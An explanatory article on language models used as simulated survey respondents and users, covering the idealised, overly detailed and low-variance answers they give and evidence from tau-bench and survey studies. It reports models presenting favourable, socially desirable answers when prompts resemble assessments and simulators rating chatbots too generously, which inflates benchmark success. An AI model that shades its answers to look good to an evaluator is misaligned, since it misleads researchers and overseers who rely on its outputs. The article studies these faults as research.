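# Overly detailed and idealised answers from language models that simulate people

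## What simulated respondents are and how their answers go wrong

Simulated respondents are large language models that answer in place of people. A researcher describes a person in the model's instructions, asks a question, and treats the output as that person's reply. A model that answers survey or interview questions is called a synthetic respondent, and one that plays somebody using a product or talking to a chatbot is called a simulated user. Pollsters, marketing departments, social scientists and AI developers all use them, largely because they are cheap. The replies read well, but they tend to be longer, better informed, more consistent and kinder than real people's, and they vary too little.

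### How a language model becomes a respondent

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text before it. This probability is written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where xₙ is the nth token. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might rate "home" as likely and "bananas" as unlikely after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". The program draws one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until it reaches a stopping point. Because the draw involves chance, the same opening can lead to many different continuations, which makes it conceivable to simulate a crowd with one program.

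The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token in a vast amount of existing text, such as news articles, computer code, forum arguments and novels. To predict this text well, it has to imitate the people in it, including the rude and confused ones. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a system that has learned to simulate many different characters. The second stage, assistant tuning, makes the model follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. According to the paper, this stage draws out and refines one character, the Assistant. Anthropic's shorter version of the theory, also titled *The persona selection model*, adds that developers promote responses in which this character is knowledgeable and helpful, and suppress those in which it is ineffective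 or harmful. Nearly every chatbot on sale has gone through both stages. A chatbot asked to play an impatient shopper has therefore already been trained to be a helpful assistant, and several of the proposed causes of the faults start from this fact.

The description of the person is the persona. An invented prompt shows how little it takes:

> You are Denise, 52, a school-bus driver in Ohio. You finished high school, earn about $38,000 a year, usually vote Republican and do not follow the news closely. Answer as Denise would. How worried are you about climate change: very, somewhat, not very, or not at all? Explain in your own words.

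Denise is not a real person. The words "Republican" and "school-bus driver" change the probabilities of the words that follow, just as "eat" makes "bananas" more likely, and the model writes a plausible continuation. To get a thousand respondents, a researcher repeats this with a thousand personas, often copying their traits from the participants in a real survey so that ages, incomes and parties appear in the right proportions. The thousand answers make up a synthetic sample, which many authors call a silicon sample.

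### Where the idea came from

Argyle and colleagues coined the term "silicon samples" in a study of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They used data on the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Each participant's race, gender, age, party, ideology and a few other answers became a short first-person backstory, and GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They wanted to measure algorithmic fidelity, their term for how accurately the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output mirror those in real groups of people.

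The main measure was correlation, which measures how closely two sets of values rise and fall together, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one. The correlation between GPT-3's votes and the participants' reported votes, calculated with a version for either-or data, was 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. GPT-3's average probability of a Trump vote in 2016 was 0.432, against 0.477 in the survey. In another test, 2,873 people read lists of four words about Democrats or Republicans and guessed whether a person or a computer had written them. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be written by a person.

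These figures are striking, but the votes were easy to predict because the backstories included the voter's party and ideology, and most partisans vote for their party. Among pure independents, the correlation fell to 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02 in the three elections. GPT-3 had also not gone through assistant tuning, unlike nearly all the models now used to simulate people. The authors claimed a match only for groups and did not expect a simulated respondent to answer as the person it was based on had.

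Much of the enthusiasm that followed came from the potential savings. The four-word study cost $29 to run on GPT-3, while one survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. People have also become hard to reach. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* estimates that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts, though Verasight sells surveys of real people and so has a stake in the comparison. Gallup has begun research on simulated respondents, and the start-up Simile has raised $100 million to build them. But in Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, Courtney Kennedy, who is in charge of its methods, rules out the practice for the center's own polls.

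### What people use them for

Surveys remain the most common use, with marketing close behind. Firms show an advertisement or a product idea to a synthetic sample before they pay for a human one. Some researchers try to copy particular individuals by building digital twins, which are synthetic respondents that each draw on data about one real person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made each twin by putting a participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text, in the prompt. Another team used transcripts of two-hour interviews.

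Other uses call for free text. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) treats a model's open-ended replies as interview material, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) lists product research among the areas where generated data is already used in place of human data. For example, a design team can ask a model to act as a test user and comment on a checkout page.

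AI developers, by contrast, need simulated users to talk to the chatbots they are testing. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service chatbots, one model plays a customer with a written goal, such as returning an item or changing a flight, while the chatbot under test works on a database of orders or bookings. An automatic check then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Developers also train assistants with simulated users, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes, so a simulated user's habits can affect how the assistant behaves.

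The most ambitious projects put many synthetic people in one simulated world and let them talk to each other. In Generative Agents, an early example, each agent repeatedly observes, remembers, reflects, plans and acts. AgentSociety runs about 10,000 agents, according to *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026).

### Four faults in one message

Take an invented case. A woman's new kettle leaks, and she contacts the shop from her phone on the way to work:

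> kettle leaks. want to send it back

Now a developer gives a model the persona of a busy mother of two with a leaking kettle who wants a refund. It might produce this:

> Hi there! I'd like to return the 1.7-litre kettle I ordered on 3 March (order 48213), as it has started leaking from the seal at the base. I'm still within your 30-day return window. As a busy mother of two, I rely on my morning tea, so this has been a little inconvenient, but I completely understand that these things happen. Thank you so much for your help!

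Every sentence is believable, and the message as a whole has four things wrong with it.

| Fault | Definition | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Excess detail | Saying more, or more specific things, than a real person would in the same place | The capacity, the date and the order number, before anyone has asked |
| Excess knowledge | Answering correctly or confidently where real people would be wrong or unsure | The exact return period and the diagnosis of the seal |
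| Excess coherence | Answers that fit the persona and one another more tightly than a real person's do | "As a busy mother of two", followed by a habit to match |
| Idealisation | Being more polite, patient, positive or socially approved than real people are | "I completely understand that these things happen" |

The pair resembles one that Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded on τ-bench in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. A person playing a customer with a disappointing air purifier typed just a name and a postcode when the chatbot asked for them, and later could not identify the order. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was a much easier customer for the chatbot on the same task. It gave the same facts in full, thankful sentences and finished in three turns, while the person needed eight.

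Excess knowledge is easiest to see when a question has a right answer. When Peng and colleagues asked about things like marketplace fees, their twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, tended to show perfect knowledge, while the people they were modelled on did not. In estimation tasks, this fault is also called hyper-accuracy. Idealisation is easiest to see when something has gone wrong. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), real customers with a failed delivery or a service problem were direct and often confrontational, while simulated customers stayed polite and hedged.

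Excess coherence is harder to spot because consistency looks like a sign of quality. Real people hold conflicting views, forget what they said two questions ago and mention things unrelated to their job or party. A reader who checks a synthetic interview for contradictions and finds none may well trust it more.

### When the answers are too much alike

Some real customers do write messages like the second one, so a single such message doesn't show that a simulation is wrong. The problem is when nearly all the simulated messages are like that. Comparing both the mean and the variance of real and simulated answers helps detect this kind of error. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, so it grows as answers spread out. Suppose nine people rate a kettle from 1 to 7 and give 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5,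 6 and 7, while nine synthetic respondents give 3, then seven 4s, then 5. Both groups have a mean of 4, but the variance is about 3.1 for the people and 0.2 for the model. A company that looked only at the mean would think the simulation was accurate and miss that some buyers hated the kettle.

Synthetic answers often spread less widely than human answers to the same question, a fault called variance compression. Peng and colleagues compared their twins with the real participants on 164 outcomes and found a narrower spread among the twins on 154. The usual measure is the ratio of the synthetic standard deviation (the square root of the variance) to the human one, where 1 means an equal spread. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports median ratios of 0.49, 0.58 and 0.63 in three collections of survey and experimental data, but 0.99 on questions from the American National Election Studies. *Answering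 the persona, not the person* (2026) tested a Gemini model and GPT-5-mini and found several questions on authority and social trust where synthetic answers varied at least as much as human ones. Most of the extra variation followed the persona, which is a separate fault called over-determination.

### Why a vivid answer can say little about a population

A survey mostly needs variety between answers rather than detail within each one. Suppose the kettle shop collects 200 real complaints of about five words each, of which 120 mention a leak, 50 a loose lid and 30 the noise. The shop can now list repairs in order of urgency. If it instead generates 200 simulated complaints of eighty words each, 195 might be about the leaking seal, because a leak is the most likely complaint about a kettle. The shop would have sixteen times as many words to read and would learn roughly one thing from them. The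 order numbers and morning tea in the simulated complaints describe customers who do not exist, whereas an odd detail from a real customer is at least evidence of something that happened.

A synthetic sample can have this problem even when its answers to each question look right on their own. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measures how well synthetic samples cover the combinations of answers that individual real people give. No model reached human-level coverage on either of two surveys. Under the main settings, all of them did worse than a crude method that drew each answer without regard to the person's other answers.

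A bigger synthetic sample does not help much either. Suppose 60% of a population would say yes to a question, and a model's synthetic respondents say yes 70% of the time. If 10,000 of them are asked, the result will almost certainly be within a point or so of 70%. The large sample nearly eliminates chance error but does not reduce the ten-point error at all. A random sample of 24 real people would typically be off by about the same amount.

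*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposed an effective sample size of this kind, and *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured one for current models. In the 2026 paper, a simulator is worth r respondents if its mean squared error equals V/r, the squared error expected from r people picked at random, where V is the average variance of a single person's answer. On 961 questions from seven survey programmes, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 23, and GPT-6 Astra scored 21. On 250 questions from polls run in October and November 2026, after every model had been trained, the range was 7 to 49. These are averages, and a model can be far off on any one question.

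Richer personas do not obviously make simulated answers more accurate. Peng and colleagues estimate that the GPT-4.1 twins, despite their 128,000 characters of personal data, gave average answers about as accurate as the average of ten people. Bang and colleagues mostly did without personas and asked each model directly for the percentage of people who would choose each option. They also tried a panel of sixteen simulated individuals, which did not consistently beat the single direct question.

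## Proposed causes of elaborate and idealised answers

Since richer personas help so little, thin descriptions are probably not the main cause. Researchers have proposed five others: assistant tuning, the ease with which a model can recall facts and write detailed answers, a tendency to give the typical answer, too much weight on the traits in the prompt, and a tendency to answer as if being graded. The evidence is strongest for tuning, because experimenters can compare the same model before and after it. The other four fit the data, but they often predict the same results as tuning.

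### Assistant tuning

Developers usually start tuning a model by training it on example answers written by people or other models, which is called supervised tuning. Preference tuning follows. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model to score answers as the raters would, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If the raters like complete and courteous answers, the language model will write more of them.

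Preference tuning can also narrow the range of answers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a model to maximise RM(x, y) − β·KL. RM is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their values after supervised tuning, and β sets how strongly that change is penalised. In theory, the best solution multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(RM/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

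Suppose that after supervised tuning, a simulated customer is equally likely to send a curt or a courteous reply, and the courteous one scores 0.1 higher. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the probability of the courteous reply rises to 88%. If it scores 0.2 higher, the probability rises to 98%, so a mild preference among raters can remove nearly all the curt replies.

This account predicts that a model will vary less after preference tuning than it did before. Kirk and colleagues tested this on LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, by generating 16 summaries of each of 500 texts. After RLHF, the 16 summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised tuning alone, though they contradicted each other about as often. The formula also predicts that a higher β should bring variety back, but raising β reduced it further. On general instructions, they found no meaningful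 difference in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short texts, but the RLHF models tended to write longer answers.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from Pew opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer option with the share of Americans who chose it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's untuned davinci scored 0.79 against the answers of political moderates, and its tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.71. The tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. OpenAI's tuned models also moved towards the views of liberal, educated and well-paid people, while AI21's tuned model stayed close to the untuned ones. The companies had published only partial descriptions of how they trained the models, so tuning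 may not be the only difference between them.

Later studies avoid that problem by using open models whose developers release versions from before and after tuning. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three such pairs, all from 2025, on 59 Pew questions about the economy. Each model answered in free text, either as an unspecified participant or as a member of one of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants. Another model then sorted the replies into Pew's answer options. In the table, error is the distance between simulated and human answers. Spreading answers evenly over the options would give an error of 0.582. A group gap of 1 means that the simulated groups differ from each other as much as the real ones do.

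| Model | Error, untuned | Error, tuned | Group gap, untuned | Group gap, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.70 | 2.06 |

Two of the three tuned models did worse than a uniform distribution. Nobody outside the leading companies can compare tuned and untuned versions of those companies' newest models, because the companies do not release the untuned versions.

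The tuning step that narrows the spread of answers seems to depend on the recipe. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B at successive stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented tuning recipe, on World Values Survey questions in twelve countries. Before tuning, the standard deviation of the model's answers was 1.22 times that of the human answers. Supervised tuning alone cut this ratio to 0.59, and the later stages left it between 0.60 and 0.64. The share of individual answers the model got right rose by less than one percentage point. Three commercial models had similar ratios on the same test: 0.58 for GPT-4o, 0.60 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher ratio, 0.87, but got fewer individual answers right than the other three.

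Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found the same early loss of variety in one version of Olmo 3 7B and a later loss in another. The first version was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models, and supervised tuning removed 62% of its variety in meaning. The second was trained on a broader mix of sources, and lost 38% at that stage and another 23% in preference tuning. A third, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, kept 93%. Narrow example data can therefore reduce variety as much as raters' preferences do.

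Their result on story writing resembles the problem in simulated interviews. In the version trained on worked answers, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A model acting as judge still preferred this version's stories to the untuned model's more than 97% of the time, so a developer who looked only at such scores would see an improvement.

Tuning helps with some simulation tasks. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 pairs of untuned and tuned models on questions from 20 datasets, scoring an even split across the answer options as 0 and a perfect match with human answers as 100. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but the gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered scores on the most divisive questions. In a statistical breakdown, tuning added 6.46 points,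 probably by improving instruction following, and subtracted 1.74 by narrowing the range of outputs. But Hu and colleagues asked the tuned models to state percentages and read the untuned models' answers from their token probabilities. A synthetic respondent has to answer as one person, and Grief-Albert and colleagues' tuned models did worse at that task.

Tuning causes variance compression, at least in open models up to 2025. It plausibly also causes excess detail and politeness, but the evidence for this is weaker. That evidence consists of what raters reward, the longer answers that Kirk and colleagues saw, and the finding from work on UserLM, a model trained to write like users, that better assistants are worse at simulating users.

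### Knowledge and effort that cost nothing

*Answering the persona, not the person* uses survey researchers' standard account of how people answer questions, taken from Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000). For example, a woman asked how often she saw a doctor last year first has to understand the question, including whether dentists count. She then searches her memory and finds two visits, judges that she has probably forgotten one, and fits "about three" to the options on the form. Each stage takes effort and can go wrong. Many people cut the process short by picking the first acceptable option, giving every item in a grid the same rating or answering "don't know". Survey researchers call this satisficing.

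A language model does not have to recall a year of visits, and it has no reason to hurry. It produces an answer from patterns in text, and a precise figure takes it no more effort than a vague one. It also does not have to type on a phone, whereas the woman with the leaking kettle wrote seven words partly because she was on her way to work. If this account is right, models should show too much knowledge wherever a question has a right answer, give too much detail wherever a person would save effort, and take none of the usual shortcuts.

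The best-known test is the "wisdom of crowds" experiment in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023). It is named after the finding that individual errors in a group's estimates largely cancel out. When Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox, the middle guess was only 9 pounds out, although the middle half of the guesses covered a range of 74 pounds. Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants ten general-knowledge questions, such as the number of bones in an adult body. With text-davinci-003, most participants gave exactly the right answer to all ten. ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed the same distortion, with most simulated participants correctly giving the melting point of aluminium as 660 degrees Celsius. Aher and colleagues named this hyper-accuracy.

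The simulated participants had only a title and a surname, so the models did not have to play anyone badly informed. An informal trial suggests that describing the character does not always help. When asked for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how far away the moon is, GPT-4 wrote about a girl who has overheard that it is 238,900 miles away, divides that by 60 miles an hour and gets 166 days.

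Hyper-accuracy certainly happens, but its cause is less clear. OpenAI's earlier models did not show it, and Aher and colleagues suspect that tuning models to be more truthful caused it. But the later models were also more capable, so they may have been able to answer more questions correctly. Testing an untuned model of the same size on the same ten questions would help to separate the two explanations.

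The results from Peng and colleagues' GPT-4.1 twins match the prediction about shortcuts. The twins showed neither the attraction effect, in which people tend to like an option more when a clearly worse version of it is beside it, nor the compromise effect, in which people tend to drift towards the middle of a range. They also showed no default effect, which is sticking with the preselected option, in a newly designed experiment, but they showed a strong one in a classic experiment. Peng and colleagues think the classic result was probably in the model's training text. If so, a model can reproduce a human shortcut that people have written about without needing shortcuts itself.

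More computation does not seem to help. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a higher reasoning setting raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it reasoned before answering. They suspect that deliberation is poorly suited to questions that people answer by rule of thumb. These results fit the idea that the problem arises because models answer without effort, but they do not prove it. To test that idea, an experimenter would have to make it harder for the model to produce words or recall information and see whether the excess detail disappears.

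### The most typical answer

A real respondent is one of many people who fit the same description, and their answers vary. Two school-bus drivers of the same age, income and party can disagree about climate change, and the same driver can give a different answer a month later. An influential theory by Zaller and Feldman (1992) treats an answer as an average of whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. A model that gives the answer most typical of a profile leaves out the variation both between people and within one person over time.

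The loss can be calculated. The variance of an answer Y among people with various profiles X splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

Human answers vary because the average answer differs between profiles and because people who share a profile disagree. Among the 14,000 Europeans studied in *Answering the persona, not the person*, the profile accounted for only 0.192 of the variance on 15 attitude questions. A model that always gave the correct average for each profile would keep 19% of the human variance, or 44% of the standard deviation.

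The most direct test is to ask the same simulated person again. In that study, the variation between repeated runs with the same persona was only 12% as large as the disagreement among real people with matching profiles. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, showed an extreme version of this. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), cited in the same study, repeatedly asked it several nuanced social-science questions and got zero or near-zero variation. They named this the "correct answer" effect because the model responded to matters of opinion as though each had one right answer.

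Pretraining penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to something people often write, so an untuned model should give minority opinions some probability, and random sampling should then produce them. Grief-Albert and colleagues did find that untuned models gave more human-like spreads of answers than tuned models, whose simulated people disagreed too little. However, tuned models were usually better at estimating the spread when asked for the percentage of people choosing each option. On this task, the error of Olmo 3 32B was 0.460 before tuning and 0.347 after it, and the error of Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.267.

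The tendency towards the typical answer therefore looks mostly like a result of tuning rather than a separate cause. Software settings have a small effect. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the program always picks the most likely token. When Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in a tuned model that had also been trained on survey answers, the ratio of synthetic to human spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

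### Too much weight on the persona

In the European data, a model that always gave the typical answer for each kind of person should keep 0.192 of the human variance. The part of the variance that followed the persona was 0.617 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. These models exaggerated the differences between kinds of people and missed the differences within each kind, and the pull towards the typical answer explains only the second error.

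One explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that listeners assume a speaker's remarks are relevant. If a friend introduces Denise as a Republican school-bus driver just before asking about climate change, the listener infers that her party and job must matter to her answer. Similarly, a writer who mentions a character's job usually makes it relevant later. Each trait in a prompt should therefore shape the reply of a model trained on such text, even though the real Denise rarely thinks about her job when she answers a pollster. This predicts overly coherent answers, in which the busy mother mentions her morning tea and the Republican repeats the party line.

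*AI-generated survey data* summarises a study by Sun and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-3.5 simulated Democrats and Republicans in the 2020 US election. The simulated Democrats voted for their own party's candidate 99.96% of the time and the simulated Republicans 99.22%, far more often than real partisans did. The tuned models of Grief-Albert and colleagues made the gaps between groups about twice as wide as they really are, while the untuned models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

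That contrast may not be due to tuning alone, because the prompts also differed. The tuned models received an instruction to simulate a member of the group, while the untuned models got the trait from an earlier turn of an interview. An instruction to play a Republican invites a performance of Republicanism, which a passing mention of the trait does not. Grief-Albert and colleagues offer a related explanation based on the persona selection model, in which a tuned model may be the Assistant character playing another character, so that the Assistant influences every role. They add that tuning may instead just make outputs less varied, which would be a simpler explanation.

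Other evidence suggests that traits don't all matter equally. Peng and colleagues' twins had extensive personal data, yet their responses differed by only 0.132 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, from those of twins given 14 demographic facts. They differed by 0.252 from the real people's responses. In the European study, the trait closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence, and when the researchers removed the leading traits, others partly took their place. So the models seem to rely on a few traits that look relevant and ignore most of the rest. A cleaner test would add a trait unrelated to the question, such as left-handedness, and check whether the answers change.

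### Answering as if under assessment

People present themselves favourably when they think somebody is judging them. For example, they tell interviewers that they vote more and drink less than they do. Researchers call this social desirability bias. A model might do something similar because its pretraining text contains many tests and questionnaires along with the answers that look good on them, and because tuning rewards answers that a rater approves of. If so, idealisation should grow when the prompt looks more like an assessment.

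Salecha and colleagues (2024) tested this with standard personality questionnaires. They varied how many questions a model saw at once, reasoning that a long list is easier to recognise as a personality test than a single question. As the number grew, the scores moved towards traits people admire, such as being outgoing and emotionally stable. Each model's training stayed the same throughout, so the shift must have come from the prompt. This is the strongest evidence for the assessment account, though it concerns models describing themselves rather than playing somebody else.

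Evidence from simulated people is less direct. Peng and colleagues found that their twins tracked the real participants less well on outcomes where one answer was clearly more respectable, and that the twins seemed more likely to give that answer. The twins trusted other people more, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. Hu and colleagues found that even the best models often did worse than a guess spread evenly across the answer options on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave "harmless" answers on race, gender, religion and sexuality whichever group it was playing.

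Tuning can explain nearly all of this even if models have no sense of being assessed, because developers train them directly to avoid offensive or cynical statements. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only by changing the setting while keeping the model the same. For example, an experimenter could put the same question to the same simulated person in an anonymous form, in a chat with a friend and in a job interview. Real people would idealise their answers most in the interview, whereas a model with a fixed habit of being agreeable would give much the same answer in all three settings.

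The human answers used for comparison are also affected by idealisation. Santurkar and colleagues note that Pew's survey panel has had problems with social desirability bias. If respondents have already made themselves sound better than they are, a model that sounds even better is further from how people actually behave than the comparison suggests.

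## Experiments in which people and simulated users do the same task

Old survey data is an imperfect standard for judging simulations, so some researchers collect human and simulated data together, under the same conditions. To test simulated users, they have people play the user in some conversations and a language model play the user in others, keeping the chatbot and the task the same. Any difference larger than chance should then come from who plays the user. This difference is the realism gap. Four teams published experiments of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Two used τ-bench, and the other two used conversations about everyday planning and shopping for clothes.

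### How τ-bench works

τ-bench, the test of customer-service chatbots in which a language model normally plays the customer, came out in 2024. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The chatbot receives the company's rules and tools for searching and changing its database, and the customer receives an instruction that the chatbot never sees. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a backlight, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

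The task counts as a success only if the automatic check finds that the database is exactly right and that the chatbot's messages contain the facts the customer needed. This makes scoring easy and consistent, but the task can fail either because the chatbot picks the wrong thermostat or because the customer forgets to mention Google Home. If the simulated customer is easier to serve than a real one, the chatbot's score will be too high.

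### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with 451 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants worked from the same instructions as the simulators and talked to the same GPT-5.2 chatbot. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, giving 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. Eighteen were commercial models, the newest including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nine were open models, and four had been trained specially to imitate people.

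They compared the customers on four kinds of behaviour:

- **Communication style:** how long the messages are, how much their length varies, and how many are polite.
- **Information pattern:** how much the customer reveals at the start, and how many identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, each message contains.
- **Clarification:** how often the customer hedges, sounds certain, asks questions or questions what the chatbot has said.
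- **Reaction to errors:** how often the customer shows frustration, makes accusations or tries another approach.

A program counted most of these by looking for particular words and patterns. For example, a message counted as polite if it contained a word like "please", "thanks" or "sorry".

People and the simulated users wrote in very different styles. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used a long dash in 59% of its messages, compared with 1.7% for people.

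Simulated users also gave excess detail, though this varied more between models. GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people on the same tasks. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, gave 4.8 identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. If a customer supplies everything at the start, the chatbot doesn't have to find out what is missing.

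People and GPT-4o also reacted differently when the chatbot made a mistake. In one airline task, the chatbot brought up the wrong booking. The participant answered "Wrong reservation", and repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the customer in the same task, apologised for not knowing which booking was the right one and told the chatbot to add three bags to the booking it had found. GPT-4o also overacted at times. When a chatbot could not find its account in a luggage exchange, GPT-4o wrote "maybe I'm cursed with bad luck today!" and said it was crossing its fingers. Overall, GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, compared with 7.3% for people.

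### Turning behaviour into a score

To combine such different measures, Zhou and colleagues used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If M is the model's value on some measure and H is the human value, the score is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

where min(M, H) is the smaller of the two. Equal values give 100. For polite messages, the calculation for GPT-4o is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), which is about 0.48, or 48 out of 100. For messages of three words or fewer, it is 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or about 7.

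The score depends only on the ratio between the two values. A model that does something in 2% of messages when people do it in 1% gets 67, the same as a model that does it in 60% when people do it in 30%. Rare habits therefore count as much as common ones. The score doesn't show the direction of the error, so a simulator that is too rude can score the same as one that is too polite.

The score for each kind of behaviour is the average of its measures. Two more scores measure how closely the chatbot's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people, across five levels of task difficulty, and how closely the model's ratings of the chatbot match people's ratings. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six scores and runs from 0 to 100.

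| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 44.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 67.1 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 45.3 | 48.9 |
| Chatbot's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 89.9 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the chatbot | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
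| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 61.7 | 60.3 |

The scores in the column for people come from comparing the groups of participants with each other, so 92.7 is roughly the best score a simulator could get. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025, came closest with 76.0. Most of the 31 models were furthest from people on communication style, where the best score was 60.8.

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show why the separate measures matter more than the total score. When it played the user, the chatbot's success rates were as close to those with real people as the rates for different groups of people were to each other, but its messages were very unlike a person's. It may be a reasonable choice for a developer who only wants a realistic success rate, but it is a poor one for training a chatbot to deal with curt customers.

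More capable models did not reliably simulate customers better. The index rose with general ability only in OpenAI's GPT series, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its later Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.6 and 61.7. This fits the earlier point that training a better assistant does not necessarily produce a better imitation of the people it assists. It also means that nobody can safely guess the scores of the later GPT-6 and Claude Fable models. The models trained to imitate people did not close the gap, and prompting GPT-5-mini to behave more like a real customer lowered its index.

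### Easier customers and kinder ratings

The chatbot completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". They attribute it to simulated customers volunteering information, tolerating mistakes and seldom losing patience.

Simulators can also rate conversations. After each conversation, participants filled in a survey about the chatbot, and the researchers had models answer the same questions about the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings were too generous on most questions. When asked whether the chatbot felt human-like, with the options no, partially and yes, its average was 1.11 steps higher than the participants', more than half the distance from no to yes. It was also 0.83 steps higher on a five-option question about using the chatbot again. But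 it was 0.15 of a step stricter than people on whether the task had succeeded. GPT-5.1 therefore idealised how pleasant the experience was, but not whether the customer got what they wanted. A company that asked simulated customers whether they would come back would probably get an overly positive answer.

The automatic check is also imperfect. Participants thought the chatbot had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as successes. Some of this disagreement is understandable, because customers can't see the database and may not notice a mistake in it, and because a chatbot that correctly refuses a forbidden refund passes the check but leaves the customer without the refund.

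Some of the tasks were also faulty. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since made many corrections. The faulty tasks affected both people and simulators, so they can't easily explain the whole gap between 63.6% and 77.8%, but they make both percentages less reliable.

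### The choice of simulator and the choice of people

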